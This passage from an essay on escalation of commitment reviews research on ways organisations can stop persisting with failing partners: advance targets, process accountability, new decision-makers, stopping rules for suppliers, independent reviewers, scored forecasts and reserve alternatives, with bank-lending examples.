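A remedy has to match the cause of the delay. An external auditor, like the ones the AI companies agreed to hire by 31 December, helps when bad news isn't reaching decision-makers, but does little for an organisation that already distrusts its partner and has no alternative. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from laboratory studies or studies of single organisations, usually banks.

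### Targets, accountability and the fear of failure

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several techniques for making people respond to evidence that a project is failing. The three that worked best were setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, judging people on how they made their decision instead of how it turned out, and making failure less threatening. Asking people to write out the advantages and disadvantages of each option worked less well, so general advice to think harder may not be enough.

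Targets help because people set them before they have a failure to excuse. A manager who agrees in January to drop a supplier unless 90% of its orders arrive by June will find it awkward to call 70% encouraging. The technique that Simonson and Staw tested also specified in advance what would happen if the target was missed. A manager who has promised only to review the contract can still renew it. She can also defeat the rule at the start by negotiating an easy target.

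Judging people on results gives them a reason to persist, because a project that is still running has not yet failed. In Simonson and Staw's experiment, accountability for results tended to increase escalation, while accountability for the decision process reduced it. But other researchers later repeated this part of the experiment, with materials as close to the original as they could make them, and found no effect. They also found none in a second attempt with stronger accountability and more participants.

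*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that process accountability takes time to work, because people search for information with less bias early in a failing project, so there is less to correct. A short experiment could therefore miss the benefit, though that wouldn't explain why the original experiment found it. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, dispute that judging people on process is always better. Process accountability can also slow an organisation down, because an official can satisfy her reviewers by consulting every committee and filing the minutes.

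Making failure less threatening should help people who persist because they can't bear to admit a bad choice. *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalating commitment* (2008) found that people with high self-esteem escalated their commitment less than those with low self-esteem, and that people also escalated less after a chance to affirm a value important to them. A bank or ministry would be more likely to promise that nobody will lose their job for reporting a failing partner than to ask staff to affirm their values. Bankers might doubt such a promise, given how often they left their banks after a borrower defaulted. A promise that also protects people who chose their partners carelessly removes a reason to choose well.

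### A new decision-maker

An organisation can have someone other than the person who made the original choice decide whether to continue. Kenneth Dunegan, a management researcher at Cleveland State University, tested this in a working organisation because most earlier research had used students. His results supported this only under some conditions, and did not support another common recommendation, reducing the risk that the project fails. The California banks that Staw and colleagues studied also recognised more losses after senior managers left.

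The laboratory evidence for changing the person responsible is weaker. This remedy assumes that people escalate their commitment because they feel responsible for the first decision, an effect that an earlier replication in Poland did not find. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's replication of Staw's work tested whether changing the responsible person reduces escalation, with mixed results. Its first experiment found no evidence that the effect was stable over time.

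One large multinational bank reassigns its loan officers every three years. An officer who hides a borrower's problems knows that her successor will soon report on the same borrower, so she has a reason to disclose them first. Boards often replace a manager only after they have decided to change course, and fixed rotation avoids this difficulty. However, a newcomer knows less about the partner and may blame a predecessor for problems that were bad luck.

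In *Early termination of failing projects*, Meyer (2012) points out that participants in most escalation experiments don't regularly make such decisions and are shown a simple project at a single point in time. A partnership involves many decisions over several years, so a technique that works once on students may wear off over the course of a ministry's partnership.

### A stopping rule for a partner

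Suppose a company buys parts from a new supplier every month. As in the earlier example, it is 80% sure that the supplier is reliable. A reliable supplier delivers on time 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 40%. An on-time delivery is worth 10 and a late one costs 20. A hedge, such as extra stock, costs 5 per delivery and cuts the loss from a late delivery to 8. Leaving the supplier costs 5, and the alternative is worth nothing.

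On these figures, the company should carry on while the next delivery has at least a 0.58 chance of arriving on time, hedge if the chance is between 0.44 and 0.58, and leave if it is lower. Few purchasing managers will want to calculate this chance every month, so the company writes the rule as a count of late deliveries. It will hedge after two late deliveries in the first four, and leave after three in the first five. A single late delivery isn't enough to trigger either step, because it never lowers the chance below 0.60.

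The rule also has to define a breach. Here, a delivery is late if it reaches the warehouse more than seven days after the contract date, whatever reason the supplier gives. The 10% failure rate for reliable suppliers already includes bad luck, so excusing it would count it twice. Clear measures may also reduce escalation directly. Meyer cites a 1984 study by Northcraft and Wolf which found that escalation isn't a problem when decision-makers have clear-cut financial information.

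If the company applied the rule to 100 new suppliers, 80 of them reliable, it could expect roughly these results.

| Rule | Reliable suppliers affected, of 80 | Unreliable suppliers affected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge after one late delivery in four | 28 | 19 |
| Hedge after two late deliveries in four | 4 | 16 |
| Leave after three late deliveries in five | 1 | 14 |

About one in five hedges under the company's rule is a false alarm. Hedging after a single late delivery would catch 3 more unreliable suppliers, but it would also affect 28 reliable ones instead of 4. Bank regulators face a similar choice, because early intervention limits losses at failing banks but burdens sound ones wrongly identified as troubled.

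A vague definition of lateness would do more damage than a slightly wrong count. If 20% of deliveries looked late whatever the supplier did, the company would hedge against 25 of the 80 reliable suppliers instead of 4. After a few false alarms, its managers would probably start to ignore the rule.

Either mistake may also influence what managers do next time. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project affected later escalation differently from abandoning a promising one too early. A company that reviews only the partners it kept too long won't learn whether it dropped others too soon. It could occasionally check how the suppliers it dropped have performed for other customers.

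### When a threshold changes the reports

The figures in the table assume that employees keep recording late deliveries honestly once the rule is in force. McNamara and colleagues studied a bank that had tried a similar safeguard in its commercial lending. When a borrower's condition deteriorated, the bank would watch the lending officer more closely or give the decision to someone else. Both measures reduced escalation.

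However, the bank relied on its lending officers to record the deterioration that would trigger the intervention. Because of this, some officers resisted downgrades and became more committed to the borrowers concerned, a reaction the researchers call intervention avoidance. The system therefore reduced escalation on some loans and increased it on others. These were real lending decisions rather than hypothetical ones given to students, but they come from one bank, so they can't show how common the reaction is elsewhere.

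Even modest avoidance would greatly weaken the stopping rule. Suppose purchasing managers like their suppliers and record only half of the late deliveries. An unreliable supplier then appears to be late 30% of the time instead of 60%, and the chance that it triggers a hedge within four deliveries falls from 82% to 35%. The company would catch 7 of its 20 unreliable suppliers instead of 16. It might also conclude from the drop in recorded late deliveries that the rule had made suppliers more punctual.

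The general problem is that a threshold changes the reporting it depends on. People have little reason to misreport a rating that triggers nothing. Once a rating triggers an intervention, the person giving it has a reason to stay on the convenient side of the threshold, and which side that is depends on what the organisation uses the rating for. Afghan units had a reason to avoid the top grade because reaching it meant losing support and mentors, while a loan officer with a favourite borrower avoids the low grades.

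An auditor can check whether lenders are avoiding downgrades by comparing borrowers' ratings with later defaults. If 10% of borrowers in the last safe grade are expected to default and 20% do, lenders have probably been keeping some there who should have been downgraded. That check takes years, so it is better to choose a trigger that the person responsible can't easily influence.

*Transactions Accounts and Loan Monitoring* describes an anonymous Canadian bank that could track the value of small businesses' collateral through their transactions accounts. The more often a borrower had exceeded the limit set by its collateral, the more likely its loan was to become troubled, and the more intensively the bank monitored it. A lending officer has less room to interpret a count of violations charitably than an opinion about the borrower's prospects, although the borrower can still try to stay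 just under the limit.

### Evaluators outside the chain of command

A reviewer who neither made a loan nor reports to the person who did has less reason to protect it. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency guidance on credit risk review systems* describes how larger American banks may have a dedicated review unit that is independent of lending. The unit's tasks include checking that lenders change risk ratings promptly and correctly. In a smaller bank, the reviewer may be a loan officer or director who had no part in the loan.

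Berg (2014) argues that banks generally reward loan officers for lending more and make risk managers responsible for limiting risk, rather than trying to align loan officers' interests with the bank's. Lending decisions then come out of a contest between the two. At the large European bank Berg studied, risk managers had to approve any mortgage classed as risky based on hard information. This rule is harder to avoid than one that depends on a loan officer's judgment.

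Evaluators can help keep evidence from getting lost on its way up an organisation, and they could do the same inside AI companies. This fails if they can't pass on what they find, or if the people in charge have other reasons to continue. SIGAR's warnings about the Afghan forces, for example, changed how those forces were rated more than they changed the timetable.

An unfavourable review doesn't always mean that an organisation should stop. Meyer describes a committee that found Amsterdam's city council should never have approved a new metro line. At the time of the finding, the line was on course to cost more than twice its estimate, but the city carried on building. That may have been escalation, or finishing the line may have been the better choice by then.

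*Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* notes that outside oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and have other adverse effects. An organisation might sensibly reserve them for partners whose failure it could not withstand.

### Forecasts that somebody scores

Written forecasts help when an organisation's belief has moved in the right direction but not far enough, a problem that an evaluator may miss. Each official records the probability that a partner will keep a particular promise by a particular date. When the date arrives, someone records the outcome as 1 if the promise was kept and 0 if it was broken, then squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome to get a penalty. A forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by writing down the probability she really believes.

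If the true chance is 0.60, an official who says 0.60 will average a penalty of 0.24, and one who says 0.80 will average 0.28. It takes about 100 forecasts for a gap this small to be twice what luck alone would typically produce. A ministry will never see 100 cases of an ally deciding whether to join a war. It can score forecasts of smaller promises, such as delivering equipment or arriving at an exercise with the agreed number of troops, although those scores are weaker evidence of whether the ally would fight.

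Much of the direct evidence for scoring comes from laboratories, where people guessing the contents of bags learned more when experimenters paid them according to their answers. Recording an assessment does not seem to be enough on its own. In *Risk and return in organizational decision making*, McNamara and Bromiley (1999) used data from specific commercial lending decisions, where managers routinely assess risk, and still found evidence that they adjusted conservatively.

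Forecasts that trigger action can be manipulated, just as risk ratings can. An official who wants to keep an ally, and knows that a forecast below 0.58 will start a review, can write 0.60 and accept a slightly worse accuracy score. Asking several people who don't manage the partnership makes this harder. Officials may also refuse to write down low numbers if they expect them to leak, because the numbers could offend the ally or encourage an enemy.

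### An alternative partner

None of these techniques will change an organisation's decision if its exit cost is too high. With the payoffs used throughout and an exit cost of 15, it should stay until reliability falls below 0.17, so a better forecast would be of almost no use to it. If keeping a second supplier ready lowers the exit cost to 5, the threshold rises to 0.50 and evidence about the first supplier becomes useful.

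The reserve can be worth paying for before anything has gone wrong. Suppose that without it the organisation could not leave until five more promises had fallen due. After a first breach, each of those promises would have a 0.60 chance of being kept and would lose the organisation 2 on average, or 10 in total. The chance of that first breach is 20%, so a reserve that makes exit free is worth at least 0.20 × 10 = 2 at the outset.

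Having an alternative also makes it routine to compare partners. Meyer describes how companies that manage a portfolio of projects weigh new proposals against current projects and may end one because another is better, but doubts that many companies follow this model exactly. Similarly, a manager who compares two suppliers every year can switch to the better one without having to declare the other a failure.

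The reserve must not depend on the same partner. Emirates' backstop for its late Boeing aircraft did, because it was an order for other Boeing aircraft. Having an alternative can also backfire, because a supplier that sees a customer preparing to leave may give its best production slots to customers who have nowhere else to go and plan to buy for decades. European governments worry that Washington may react in a similar way if they prepare to rely on it less.
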